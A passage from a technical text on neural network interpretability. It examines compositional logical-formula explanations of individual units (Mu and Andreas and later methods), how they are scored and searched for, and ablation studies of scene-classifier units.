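Network dissection does better on the scene classifier, as we would expect given Broden's many labels for indoor and outdoor scenes. Linear explanations have an advantage because they use up to ten concepts, while the other methods use one. The SigLIP-based version may also benefit because a related SigLIP model made the predictions in the test, although the label-based version also outperforms the older methods.

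A stricter test replaces the unit's activations with those predicted from its description and measures how well this preserves the network's output. A perfect description would score 1, and always using the unit's average activation would score 0. On the ResNet-50, linear explanations from SigLIP scored 0.07 and network dissection scored 0.02. Even a weighted list of concepts therefore leaves out most of what a typical unit contributes to the output.

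## Describing a unit with a logical formula

A weighted sum of concepts or a logical formula can describe a unit that responds to more than one thing. The formula is closer to network dissection because it uses the same on-and-off masks. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) proposed using formulas because a single label can be wrong. For example, a unit labelled "dog" may also respond to other things, or only to some dogs. Their method joins Broden's concepts with AND, OR and NOT and searches for the formula whose mask best matches the unit's.

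### From masks to formulas

Every formula has a mask, computed pixel by pixel from the masks of its concepts. The mask for "water OR river" covers every pixel where either label applies. "Bed AND bedroom" covers only the beds in photographs labelled as bedrooms, because a scene label applies to the whole image. "NOT blue" covers every pixel that isn't blue. The IoU of a formula with a unit is calculated as it is for a single concept.

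Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Their probe images were the ADE20K part of Broden, which has labels for 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours. As in the original method, each unit was active at 0.5% of positions. Their example of how a formula grows is unit 483:

| Description | IoU with unit 483 |
|---|---|
| blue | 0.006 |
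| river | 0.08 |
| water | 0.14 |
| water OR river | 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.16 |

Adding rivers to the formula raises the score a little because the unit is also active on some pixels labelled "river" but not "water". Leaving out blue pixels raises it a little more, so the unit seems to respond more to water that is brown, green or grey. "NOT blue" is useful only as part of a formula, because by itself it covers most of every photograph and scores 0.004.

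There are too many possible formulas to test them all. If each step adds one concept with OR, AND or AND NOT, there are about 12 billion formulas with three terms and about 5 × 10³⁴ with ten, counting different orders separately. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search, which first scores all single concepts and keeps the ten best. Each later step combines each of the ten kept formulas with every concept, using each of the three operators, then scores the roughly 33,000 results and keeps the ten best. After nine of these steps, the search has scored about 300,000 formulas with up to ten terms, and the one with the highest IoU becomes the unit's description.

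The search keeps ten formulas at each step because the best short formula is not always the best start for a longer one. The best single label for unit 34 is "bed", but its best three-term formula is "child's room OR dorm room OR youth hostel", which doesn't contain "bed". A search that kept only the top formula could not have found it. Even with ten, beam search can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses this problem with an exact search. Beam search is also slow. Oikarinen and colleagues needed about 92 hours to find three-term formulas for a layer of 2,048 units, compared with about one hour for single labels.

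### The bullring unit

Network dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A three-term formula, "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court", raises the IoU to 0.12. A ten-term formula raises it to 0.17 by adding batter's boxes, baseball stadiums, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, and excluding football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields in general, except football fields.

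The first part of this conclusion is convincing. When the unit is labelled "bullring", all its activity on tennis courts counts as an error, although a person would easily see what the two have in common. The original method could label the unit with only one kind of sports field, and the resulting label was rare and misleading.

The exception for football fields is less certain. A NOT term can only remove pixels that the rest of the formula covers, so this one affects only places labelled as both a football field and something else in the formula, such as a pitch. The unit was less active there in the probe images, perhaps because of a few photographs. Hesse and colleagues found that the concepts excluded by NOT terms did not suppress units, so the formula isn't evidence that football fields suppress this one.

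### One idea or several?

Across all 512 units, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten terms, and longer formulas added little. Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 31% were polysemantic, meaning that their formulas combined unrelated concepts.

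| Kind of unit | Units | Example of a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Similar things with related names | 50 | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field |
| Things that look alike but have unrelated names | 28 | cradle OR bus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| Polysemantic | 40 | bookcase OR fire station OR book |

The second kind is the most interesting. Cradles, buses and fire escapes have little in common, but Mu and Andreas think the unit detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. An odd list of objects can therefore mean that the dataset lacks a label for what they share, rather than that the unit detects several unrelated things. Researchers could test the vertical-rail explanation by showing the unit garden fences or prison bars, which have vertical rails but aren't in the formula.

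The line between the second and fourth kinds depends on the reader's judgement. Unit 27's formula includes cockpits, waves, viaducts, tents, dams, fountains and ice, and Mu and Andreas classed it as a detector of "dome-like things". Unit 13's includes islets, caverns, canopies, rope bridges and carousels, and they classed it as polysemantic. Another reader might well have done the opposite. The IoU doesn't help with this choice, because it measures how well the whole list fits the unit, whether or not the items have anything in common. The bookcase and fire station unit scores 0.116 with its ten-term formula, well above Unit 27's 0.066.

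The result also depends on how much of a unit's activity the researchers examine. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* repeats the inspection with another 128 units, but finds a separate formula for each of several ranges of activation. A unit counts as polysemantic unless all its formulas are related. This test is stricter because a unit may respond to sports fields when strongly active and to something different when weakly active.

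### Why the score had to rise

The best score cannot fall when the search allows longer formulas, because every short formula is still available. The increase from 0.059 to 0.099 is therefore weak evidence that formulas capture something that single labels miss, even though Mu and Andreas report that it is statistically significant. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, point out that the method uses the same metric to choose a formula and to grade it. In four networks, they found that three-term formulas had a higher IoU than single labels for at least 99.8% of units.

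A short calculation shows how easily a formula can gain another term. Suppose its IoU is J, and OR adds some pixels that it didn't cover before. If the unit is active on a share s of these new pixels, the IoU rises whenever

s > J / (1 + J)

For J = 0.05, the unit has to be active on only 4.8% of the new pixels. That is still about ten times its average activity, so the new term carries some information, but the unit can be inactive on 95% of a concept in its formula. The average scene in Broden has only 38 images, so a unit that happened to be active all over two of them would meet the threshold. With more than a thousand concepts to choose from at each step, some will probably meet it by chance. Excluding a concept with AND NOT raises the score if the unit is active on less than the same 4.8% of the pixels removed.

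A higher score can come with a worse description. The best single label for unit 32 is "red", with an IoU of 0.045. The best three-term formula is "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", which scores 0.058. Mu and Andreas summarise the unit as detecting "red things", so the search replaced the right label with a list of examples. The limit on IoU for large concepts probably explains this. Red covers many more pixels than the unit can be active on, while a few reddish places cover an area closer in size to the unit's active area.

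Some formulas also look more detailed than they are. The formula for unit 26 joins ten terms with OR, but only eight are different, because "aqueduct" and "viaduct" each appear twice. The repeats don't change what the formula matches.

Mu and Andreas also found that longer formulas distinguish more units. With single labels, 15 units were labelled "pool table", and only 42% of the labels belonged to just one unit. This rose to 97% for three-term formulas and 100% for ten-term formulas. They take this as a sign that units are highly specialised. However, there are billions of possible formulas, so two units could hardly share one unless they were almost identical. Three units had the formula "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two had "sink OR toilet OR countertop". These count as two different concepts, but all five units probably respond to bathroom fittings.

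The search also returns a formula for a unit that has learned nothing. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* applied its version of the search to untrained networks and mostly got combinations of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". We would expect this from random activity, because a formula that covers more pixels catches more of that activity. Such control runs show which formulas to distrust in a trained network.

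### Other ways to grade a formula

Makinwa and colleagues propose grading formulas by a different measure from the one that chose them. Their detection accuracy is

number of images where the unit is active on the concept / number of images that contain the concept

where the "concept" can be a whole formula. Any overlap counts, however small. By this measure, single labels beat three-term formulas for 56% of the units in a ResNet-18, 54% in a ResNet-50 and 56% in a DenseNet-161, but only 38% in an AlexNet. As formulas grew to ten terms, the average IoU kept rising while the average detection accuracy generally fell.

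This measure has the opposite bias, because it doesn't penalise labels that are too narrow. Precision has the same flaw, and it failed the missing-labels test of Oikarinen and colleagues. If unit 106 responds to every bullring and to most other sports fields, "bullring" gets a perfect score and the better description gets a lower one. So the roughly even split between labels and formulas doesn't show that half of the formulas are worthless.

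Detection accuracy may be more useful for deciding when to stop. Makinwa and colleagues ran the usual search but ended it as soon as another term failed to raise a unit's detection accuracy. With this rule, 245 of the ResNet-18's 512 units kept a single label. They judged that 179 of these labels expressed the common idea behind the longer formula, which suggests that many long formulas are wordy versions of one concept.

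In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) were concerned that a small IoU might be due to chance. Their method, INVERT, also builds formulas by beam search, but it scores them by AUC, the probability that an image that fits the formula activates the unit more than one that doesn't. AUC has a standard significance test. For one unit, a deliberately poor description failed the test with a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's own descriptions all had p-values below 0.005. These p-values are too low, because the test assumes the formula was chosen in advance, whereas INVERT picks the best of a great many formulas using the same images.

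INVERT also shows that a formula's breadth matters as much as its length. For one unit in a ResNet-18, the best three-term formula was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96. When Bykov and colleagues required the formula to fit at least 1% of the images, the best one became "(public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car", with an AUC of 0.82. The first formula is more precise, but the second describes more of the images that might activate the unit. Researchers have to choose between them, because no score can determine which is better.

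### Do the formulas hold for new images?

To separate real patterns from accidents, researchers could choose each formula using some of the images and calculate its score on the held-out rest. An extra term should improve the score on the held-out images only if it describes something the unit responds to, and not just a few unusual photographs in the first set. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* does this for weighted sums, using 70% of the images to fit the description, 10% to tune it and 20% to test it.

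Mu and Andreas chose and scored their formulas on the same images, and there seems to be no published held-out test of their ten-term formulas. The closest is by Oikarinen and colleagues, who tested three-term formulas on 10,000 new ImageNet photographs. They used SigLIP to estimate the probability that each concept was present, and combined the probabilities according to the formula:

a AND b = a · b
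a OR b = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)
NOT a = 1 − a

The result is a prediction of how active the unit will be. They then correlated the predictions with the real activations.

| Description | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Network dissection, one label | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| Mu and Andreas, three terms | 0.140 | 0.047 |
| INVERT, one label | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| INVERT, three terms | 0.234 | 0.110 |

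The extra terms improved the predictions in three of the four comparisons, so they are not all accidents. But the improvement for Mu and Andreas's method is small, and a correlation of 0.14 means the formula accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the unit's activity. On the transformer, INVERT's formulas did worse than its single labels. INVERT chooses both by AUC, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee a high correlation.

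As with single labels, a network trained on scenes would probably have suited Broden's concepts better. Formulas are also at a disadvantage whenever the test uses actual activation values, because they describe a unit as either on or off. For example, "snowmobile OR dog" cannot express that the unit responds much more strongly to snowmobiles than to dogs.

Researchers have also used pictures from the web to test labels that combine two concepts. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), they tested a unit labeled "mountain, bushes", meaning both together, with pictures from Google Images that matched both words. Sen Sarma and colleagues later tested the label "snow, mountain" in the same way. On the images used to choose it, this label had separated strong from weak responses almost perfectly, with a coverage of 0.998. Of the new pictures, 80% activated the unit, just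 enough to confirm the label, but so did 40% of the pictures for other labels. Coverage ignores images with middling activations, so the comparison exaggerates the drop, but the unit was still less selective than its coverage suggested.

Formulas match people's descriptions of units poorly. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced MILAN, measured how similar automatic descriptions were to human ones in four networks. Network dissection's labels scored between 0.21 and 0.25, and formulas between 0.01 and 0.03. The comparison is partly unfair, because the version of network dissection in this test had a larger vocabulary. The measure also compares wording, and people don't write descriptions as chains of ORs. People would call unit 106 a detector of sports fields, but a reader has to work that out from the formula.

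### Units that read sentences

The method needs only units that can be on or off and concepts that can be true or false, so it also works for text. Mu and Andreas applied it to a network that performs natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The network was trained on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which has 570,000 sentence pairs.

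They studied the 1,024 units of the last hidden layer, each of which produces one number per sentence pair. A unit counted as active if this number was above zero. They used 10,000 other sentence pairs as the probe dataset and left out units that were active for fewer than 500 of them.

Instead of objects and colours, the concepts were simple facts about the sentences:

- whether the premise contains a particular word, for the 2,000 most common words, and the same for the hypothesis
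- whether either sentence contains a particular part of speech, such as a plural noun
- whether the two sentences share more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their words

The search also uses an operator called NEIGHBORS, because a unit might respond to a group of words with similar meanings. NEIGHBORS takes a word and finds the five closest words in GloVe, a model that represents each word as a vector based on the words that appear near it in large amounts of text. NEIGHBORS(couch) is true if any of the five words closest to "couch" appears, so the search doesn't have to find and add each one separately.

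Many of the formulas were crude rules. Unit 870 is active mainly when the premise contains "man" and the hypothesis doesn't, and it raises the score for "contradiction". Unit 99 is active when the sentences share more than 75% of their words, and it raises the score for "implies". Unit 15 responds to hypotheses with words such as "sitting", "eating" or "sleeping", and unit 39 responds to those with "nobody". Both raise the score for "contradiction".

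These rules often give the right answer on this corpus. Earlier work had found that "nobody" and "sleeping" are the two words in it most closely associated with contradictions. But the rules have little to do with understanding the sentences. A premise about a man and a hypothesis about a person can easily both be true. Other researchers had already suspected that networks use such shortcuts, and the formulas show that some of these shortcuts correspond to individual units.

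IoU scores for language units are not comparable with those for vision units, because every vision unit was active at 0.5% of positions, whereas a language unit could be active for any share of the sentence pairs above 5%. Unit 473 has an IoU of 0.586, the highest of the language units that Mu and Andreas discuss in detail, yet they call it unclear. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the hypothesis. Most sentence pairs probably meet these conditions. If nearly all do, the high score mainly reflects that the unit is active more than half the time.

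### When a clear unit is a bad sign

Mu and Andreas tested whether networks are more accurate when they rely on units that people can understand. For each unit, they measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activate the unit, then checked whether this accuracy was related to the IoU of the unit's formula.

A unit's IoU was positively correlated with accuracy in the scene classifier (r = 0.31) and negatively correlated with it in the language network (r = −0.60). Mu and Andreas attribute the difference to the concepts available to the search. Recognising beds and sinks helps a network recognise bedrooms and bathrooms, so a vision unit that matches such concepts is probably useful. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on what both mean, which no short rule about individual words can capture. A language unit that such a rule describes well has probably learned a shortcut,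 and the network makes more mistakes when it uses shortcuts.

The effect of formula length fits this explanation. In vision, the correlation became stronger as formulas got longer and described the units better. In language, the negative correlation was clearest with short formulas, which can express only the simplest rules.

Neither correlation shows that a unit's clarity affects accuracy. A unit that matches pool tables is active mostly on pictures of game rooms, which may be easy to classify for many reasons. In language, the IoU also depends on how often a unit is active, which could account for part of the correlation. Comparing only units that are active about equally often would help to rule this out.

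Makinwa and colleagues repeated the vision measurement of the correlation between IoU and the network's accuracy, using three-term formulas for the units of a ResNet-18. On images where the unit was active or the formula applied, the correlation was 0.27, close to the original result. On images where both were true, it was only 0.12. Detection accuracy correlated more strongly with the network's accuracy on both sets of images, at 0.33 and 0.49 respectively. How much interpretable units seem to help therefore depends on the measure of interpretability and the choice of images.

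### Predicting the effect of an edit

If a formula describes a unit correctly, it should help to predict what happens when the input changes. Mu and Andreas tested this in the scene classifier. They looked for units that strongly influence a category but whose formulas include a feature that shouldn't matter for that category, then edited photographs by hand to add or remove the feature. For example, a unit that responds to water that isn't blue contributes strongly to "swimming hole". When they turned the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the prediction changed to "grotto".

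Several of the four scene classifiers they tested made this mistake, including some whose units they had not examined. The bias may therefore come from the training photographs, which all four networks share. Another edit added an igloo to a picture of a corridor, because one unit that contributes to "clean room" also responds to igloos and ice. The ResNet-18 changed its prediction to "clean room", but not all of the other networks did.

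Edits to sentences worked in a similar way. Adding "nobody" to a hypothesis made the language network predict a contradiction when the premise neither implied nor contradicted the hypothesis.

For images, the prediction usually stayed the same if the added object was too small. The igloo worked reliably in different sizes and positions, but another addition, meant to produce "fire escape", was less reliable.

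These examples show that a formula can lead researchers to a real weakness in a network, which a high IoU alone can't show, but they don't show how often this works. A peer reviewer whose comments appear in NeurIPS's *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) wrote that the work offers "tantalizing examples, but no large-scale measurements". A larger study would report how many edits succeeded and compare them with edits of the same size that are unrelated to any formula.

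Even a successful edit doesn't prove that the unit caused the change. Adding an igloo to an image of a corridor affects many units, and any of them could have changed the prediction. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as proof of cause and effect. To find out what a unit contributes, researchers have to change the unit itself while keeping the image the same.

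## Improving the search for formulas

The search that Mu and Andreas used describes only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations, can miss the best formula, and needs hand-drawn masks. Later methods deal with these problems separately.

### Formulas for weaker activations

Later layers receive a unit's weak activations as well as its strong ones. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* therefore gives each unit several formulas, one for each range of its activations. The method collects the unit's non-zero activations on the probe images and sorts them into five groups with K-means, which puts similar values together. Each group's lowest and highest values set the ends of a range. For each range, the method makes a mask with a one wherever the activation falls inside the range, then searches for the formula, of up to three concepts, that best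 matches the mask.

Many of the formulas for weak activations were default formulas, mostly the same combinations of colours that the search finds in untrained networks. The table shows how often this happened in two scene classifiers. The ResNet-18 applies ReLU to the examined layer, so its lowest activation range is close to zero. The DenseNet-161 does not, so its lowest range contains strongly negative values and its middle range is close to zero.

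| Activation range | Mean IoU, ResNet-18 | Default formulas, ResNet-18 | Default formulas, DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 5% |

In both networks, activations near zero rarely match anything specific, but strongly negative activations in the DenseNet usually do. This fits the finding by Hesse and colleagues that some concepts suppress units.

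The lowest range in the ResNet-18 has the highest IoU but the least informative formulas. This can happen because the range and the formula both cover many pixels, so they overlap a lot by chance. If a range included 35% of all pixels and a formula covered half of them, their IoU would be 0.26 by chance. Scores from different ranges are therefore not comparable.

In the activation ranges above those with default formulas, the concepts tend to become more specific as the activation rises. For example, one unit matches streets in increasingly specific settings. Weaker activations also tend to surround the object that the strongest ones match. Some of this may come from enlarging the activation maps, because interpolation puts a ring of intermediate values around every peak. A formula for a middle range could then describe whatever is usually next to the object, even if the unit doesn't respond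 to those surroundings.

Other units match unrelated things, such as windmills, closets and amusement parks, at different strengths. The researchers judged about 85% of the units they inspected to be polysemantic, compared with 31% in the original study. But each unit has five formulas of three concepts each, so an unrelated concept is more likely to appear.

The weaker activations also affect the network's output. Deleting those in the lowest range changed 9.7% of the ResNet-18's predictions, and deleting any one of the other ranges changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. The network's predictions therefore depend partly on activity that no formula describes well. But deleting only the strongest 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions, so the strongest activations probably have a far larger effect relative to their number.

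### Skipping formulas that cannot win

Running the original search on five ranges would take over five hours per unit. To save time, the researchers calculate the highest IoU a candidate formula could have and skip the candidate if that value is too low.

Suppose a candidate joins a formula L to a concept R. In a given image, the unit is active at M pixels, of which L covers I_L and R covers I_R. Without building the candidate's mask, we know that the number of active pixels it covers is at most

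- min(I_L + I_R, M) for L OR R
- min(I_L, I_R) for L AND R
- min(I_L, M − I_R) for L AND NOT R

The method also needs the smallest possible size of the candidate's mask. For OR, the mask is smallest when L and R overlap as much as possible, and they can't overlap more than the rectangles drawn around them do. With Î for the limit on covered active pixels and Ŝ for the minimum mask size, each summed over all images, and M now summed in the same way,

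IoU ≤ Î / (M + Ŝ − Î)

For example, suppose a unit is active at 10 pixels. "Lamp" covers 8 pixels, 4 of them active, and "candle" covers 6 pixels, 3 of them active. "Lamp OR candle" can cover at most 7 active pixels. If the rectangles around the lamp and the candle don't touch, the formula's mask has exactly 14 pixels, so its IoU is at most 7/(10 + 14 − 7), or 0.41. If the beam is already full of formulas that score above 0.45, the search can skip this formula. Without the rectangles, the search would have to allow for a mask of only 8 pixels, which would raise the limit to 0.64, so it would have to check the formula.

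The limit is never below the true score, so the search finds the same formula as an ordinary beam search. For the strongest activations, it cut the average number of formulas to check per unit from 39,656 to 129, and the time from about an hour to less than two minutes. A version that didn't estimate the size of the combined mask still had to check 5,990.

### When beam search misses the best formula

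A beam search can only build on the formulas it has kept. Suppose a unit is active at ten positions, all on red cars, and four of these cars are on a racetrack where nothing else is red.

| Description | Positions covered | Active positions covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| racetrack | 8 | 4 | 0.29 |
| car | 50 | 10 | 0.20 |
| red | 60 | 10 | 0.17 |
| racetrack AND red | 4 | 4 | 0.40 |
| red AND car | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

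The best single concept is "racetrack", but the best pair is "red AND car". A search that keeps only "racetrack" never tries this pair. Keeping five concepts helps only if "red" or "car" is among them. Broden's list is so long that five narrower concepts could easily score higher than both.

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* presents a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU among those built by adding one concept at a time with OR, AND or AND NOT, usually up to three concepts. This excludes formulas that join two pairs, such as "(red AND car) OR (blue AND boat)".

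The method starts by separating pixels that have exactly one concept label from pixels that have several. The IoU then becomes

IoU = (I₁ + I₂) / (N + E₁ + E₂)

N is the number of pixels where the unit is active. I is the number of active pixels that the formula covers, and E is the number of inactive pixels it covers. The subscript 1 stands for pixels with one label and 2 for pixels with several. This is the usual IoU, but the split makes it easier to predict. Among pixels with one label, OR between two different concepts adds their counts, AND removes every pixel because none can satisfy both concepts, and AND NOT leaves the first concept's pixels unchanged. The counts are uncertain only for pixels with several labels, so the method calculates a minimum and a maximum for those.

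The search uses these numbers to calculate the lowest and highest IoU that each unfinished formula could reach with its remaining terms. If one formula is certain to lead to an IoU of at least 0.08, the search can discard every formula whose highest possible IoU is below that. It always continues with the most promising formula, until none are left. To save time, it first makes rough estimates from totals for the whole dataset, and calculates tighter ones image by image only for formulas that reach the front of the queue. For an average unit of a ResNet-18, it made about 128 million estimates but calculated the exact IoU of only 47 formulas.

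| Probe dataset | Exact search, per unit | Original beam search | Beam search with the new estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 25 concepts | 0.08 s | 2.8 s | 0.17 s |
| ADE20K, 847 concepts | 91 s | 450 s | 12 s |
| Broden | 5,768 s | 5,929 s | 123 s |

The exact search is fast on Cityscapes and this version of ADE20K because their labels never overlap, which removes the uncertainty. On Broden it takes about as long as the original beam search, so a layer of 512 units would take about 34 days on one graphics card, compared with about 18 hours for the faster beam search.

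On Broden, beam search returned a different formula from the exact search for 9% of units in a ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161. Some of these formulas had the same IoU as the best one, but beam search found a lower-scoring formula for about 7%, 23% and 28% of all units, respectively. The losses in IoU were small. Among the ResNet-18 units with different formulas, the average IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the exact search.

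A small gain in score can still change a unit's description completely. For unit 30 of the ResNet-18, beam search joined balcony interior, indoor control tower and home dinette with OR, which scored 0.088. The exact search found "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", which scored 0.100 and suggests that the unit responds to dining tables. The change for unit 41 is less convincing, because replacing "butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat" with "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop" raised the score by only 0.0004. By the calculation of Yan and colleagues, Broden has far too few independent images to guarantee a difference that small, so the first formula could easily score higher on another set of photographs.

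### Masks for any list of concepts

Neither method can use a concept that has no masks. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replace hand-drawn masks with masks from an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which can outline things it was not specifically trained on. The user writes a list of concepts, and the model assigns each pixel to the concept that fits it best. The segmentation network that Bau and colleagues used in 2020 was limited to the concepts in its training data.

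Users can also write several lists, such as one for bird species and one for bird parts. The model makes a separate set of masks for each list, so a pixel can count as both "blue jay" and "wing". La Rosa and Gilpin then divide each unit's activations into five ranges and search for formulas as in the clustered method.

They compared the two kinds of masks on datasets that people had already labelled, and used the labels as the list of concepts. The table shows the average IoU for the highest activation range of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with masks from a model called CAT-Seg.

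| Probe dataset | Human masks | Model masks |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal-Context | 0.077 | 0.079 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.078 | 0.080 |
| Pascal VOC | 0.077 | 0.051 |

On Pascal-Context and COCO-Stuff, the differences are tiny compared with the variation between units, which has a standard deviation of about 0.05. CAT-Seg's masks did much worse on Pascal VOC, probably because that dataset has labels for only 20 kinds of object. People can leave a wall unlabelled, but CAT-Seg has to assign it to one of those 20. A conventional segmentation model with its own, longer list of labels scored 0.084 on the same photographs.

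Formulas from human and model masks can have similar scores but contain different concepts. On ADE20K, they shared only 56% of their concepts in the highest range, where the labels are most informative. Some differences are harmless, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what is probably the same kind of device. Others are mistakes, such as vertical tanks that the model labelled as arcade machines. For about 19% of the concepts, the two methods chose things that don't usually appear in the same pictures.

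Changing the list can also change the masks of concepts that were already on it. If "animal" and "cat" are both on the list, the model must label every cat as one or the other. Adding a concept can change the labels of uncertain pixels anywhere in the dataset, so La Rosa and Gilpin recommend remaking all the masks for the new list. The model is also poor at abstract patterns, because it learned from phrases such as "a photo of a" followed by the name of an object. This is a problem for network dissection because units often respond to patterns.

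Model masks are most useful where no suitable human masks exist. La Rosa and Gilpin tested a bird classifier using lists of species, colours, shapes and parts. In the highest range, the formulas averaged an IoU of 0.077. Formulas based on ADE20K's human masks averaged 0.052 and included "pool table", a concept unlikely to help explain how a network recognises birds. In a survey, 100 people rated the relevance of the concepts to the task at 4.30 out of 5 for the open-vocabulary formulas and 1.51 for those based on ADE20K.

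The researchers refined the bird lists several times after looking at the results. This is a sensible way to find missing concepts, but every addition also makes an accidental match more likely.

### How long a formula should be

The highest possible IoU approaches 1 as formulas get longer, so researchers need another reason to stop adding terms. Most later studies stop at three concepts, which is a reasonable limit, but a shorter formula is better if the last term doesn't improve the score on new images. If a longer formula lists things with an obvious common name, researchers should use that name instead.

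AND NOT terms need a separate check because they can suggest exclusions that the dataset doesn't test. For one unit, beam search found "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no such pictures. "(Flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" covers exactly the same pixels without suggesting this. Before publishing an AND NOT term, researchers should count the images that test it and drop the term if there are only a few.

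A unit's best formula is uninformative if it is one of the default formulas or its IoU is below 0.04, so researchers should report that the unit has no clear match. If a very different formula scores almost as well as the best one, they should report both. The exact search is especially slow on units without a clear match, so researchers can use the faster beam search on the whole layer and run the exact search only on the units they want to discuss.

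Formulas for several ranges quickly become too much to read. Five formulas of three concepts can include 15 concepts per unit, so three units can exceed the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest for one explanation. Even a single formula is hard for people without training. La Rosa and Gilpin concluded from their survey that, for now, formulas are useful mainly to the researchers and developers who train the models.

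## Removing units from a classifier

A label or formula describes where a unit is active, but even a perfect snow detector may have no effect on the network's output.

Because their classifier of human actions was linear, Zhou and colleagues could calculate what each unit contributed to a prediction. The classifier's score for an action is s = Σₙ wₙxₙ, where xₙ is the summed activation of unit n and wₙ is its learned weight. Setting xₙ to zero lowers the score by exactly wₙxₙ, so these products show which units led to a prediction. For one photograph classified as "fishing", the units that contributed most were labeled person, tree, river and water. The classifier mistook a photograph of gardening for "cutting vegetables", apparently because a unit labeled table responded to the ground.

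Most networks have several layers after the unit, with non-linear functions between them, so a single product doesn't give the unit's effect. Researchers measure this effect by ablation, setting the unit to zero for every image and checking how much accuracy falls. They don't retrain the network, because the remaining units could learn to replace the missing one during retraining.

### The ski resort units

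Bau and colleagues removed some of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier. They measured accuracy on a separate yes-or-no question for each of the 365 scene types, such as "is this a ski resort?". For that question, images of ski resorts and images of all other scenes each made up half the score, so a network that always answered no would score 50%.

They first removed each unit alone and ranked the units by how much its removal reduced accuracy on ski resorts. The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed units in groups. To avoid picking units that mattered only by chance, they ranked the units on the training images and measured the effect of removing groups on held-out images.

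| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units left the network almost unable to recognise ski resorts but barely affected its overall accuracy. The other scenes showed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy for that scene to 53.0% on average, while removing all the other units instead reduced it by 3.6 points.

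If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, an accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63 of the 100 held-out ski resorts. With 20 units removed, it recognises about 7. Overall accuracy falls by 0.7 points, or about 256 of the 36,500 held-out photographs, so about 200 of the lost photographs must show other scenes. The 20 units are therefore important for recognising ski resorts but not specific to them, presumably because a snow unit, for example, also helps with glaciers.

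The result of keeping only 20 units is harder to interpret. That network classifies only 2.1% of all photographs correctly, so it may well label many other scenes as ski resorts. If it recognised 90% of ski resorts but also mislabelled 35% of other photographs as ski resorts, it would still score about 77.7%. The 20 units carry information about ski resorts, but the network may not be able to identify ski resorts reliably with those units alone.

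### Do the labels predict the damage?

Bau and colleagues chose the four units by how much removing them reduced accuracy, and looked at their labels afterwards. Accuracy would have dropped just as much if the units had matched no concept. Snow, mountains, houses and trees are plausible things to look for in a ski resort, but people would probably have accepted "sky" or "person" just as easily.

In a separate comparison, Bau and colleagues counted the scenes for which each unit was among the four most important. The average was just under three scenes per unit. Units that were important for many scenes tended to match a concept better, with a higher IoU, than units that were important for one scene or none. Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detectors break scene recognition down into simpler problems.

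The frequency of objects could also explain this correlation. Trees and beds appear in many kinds of scene, so their detectors are useful for recognizing many scenes. The segmentation network that supplied the masks is probably also better at segmenting common objects, which would raise the IoU of those detectors.

In an earlier study, Zhou and colleagues (2018) ran a more direct test by predicting the damage from the concept scores. They trained five AlexNets on the same scenes from different starting weights. For every unit in the last convolutional layer, they recorded its IoU with each Broden concept and found the scene whose accuracy fell most when they removed the unit. They then trained a simple classifier on units from three of the networks to predict this scene from the IoU scores, and tested it on the other two.

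The prediction was right for 38.67% of the units, or 198 of 512. Random guessing among 365 scenes would be right 0.3% of the time, although always guessing the most frequently damaged scene would do better. This is good evidence that a unit's concepts are related to its role. But the prediction used a unit's scores for all the concepts, so the result doesn't show how much a person could predict from the single best label.

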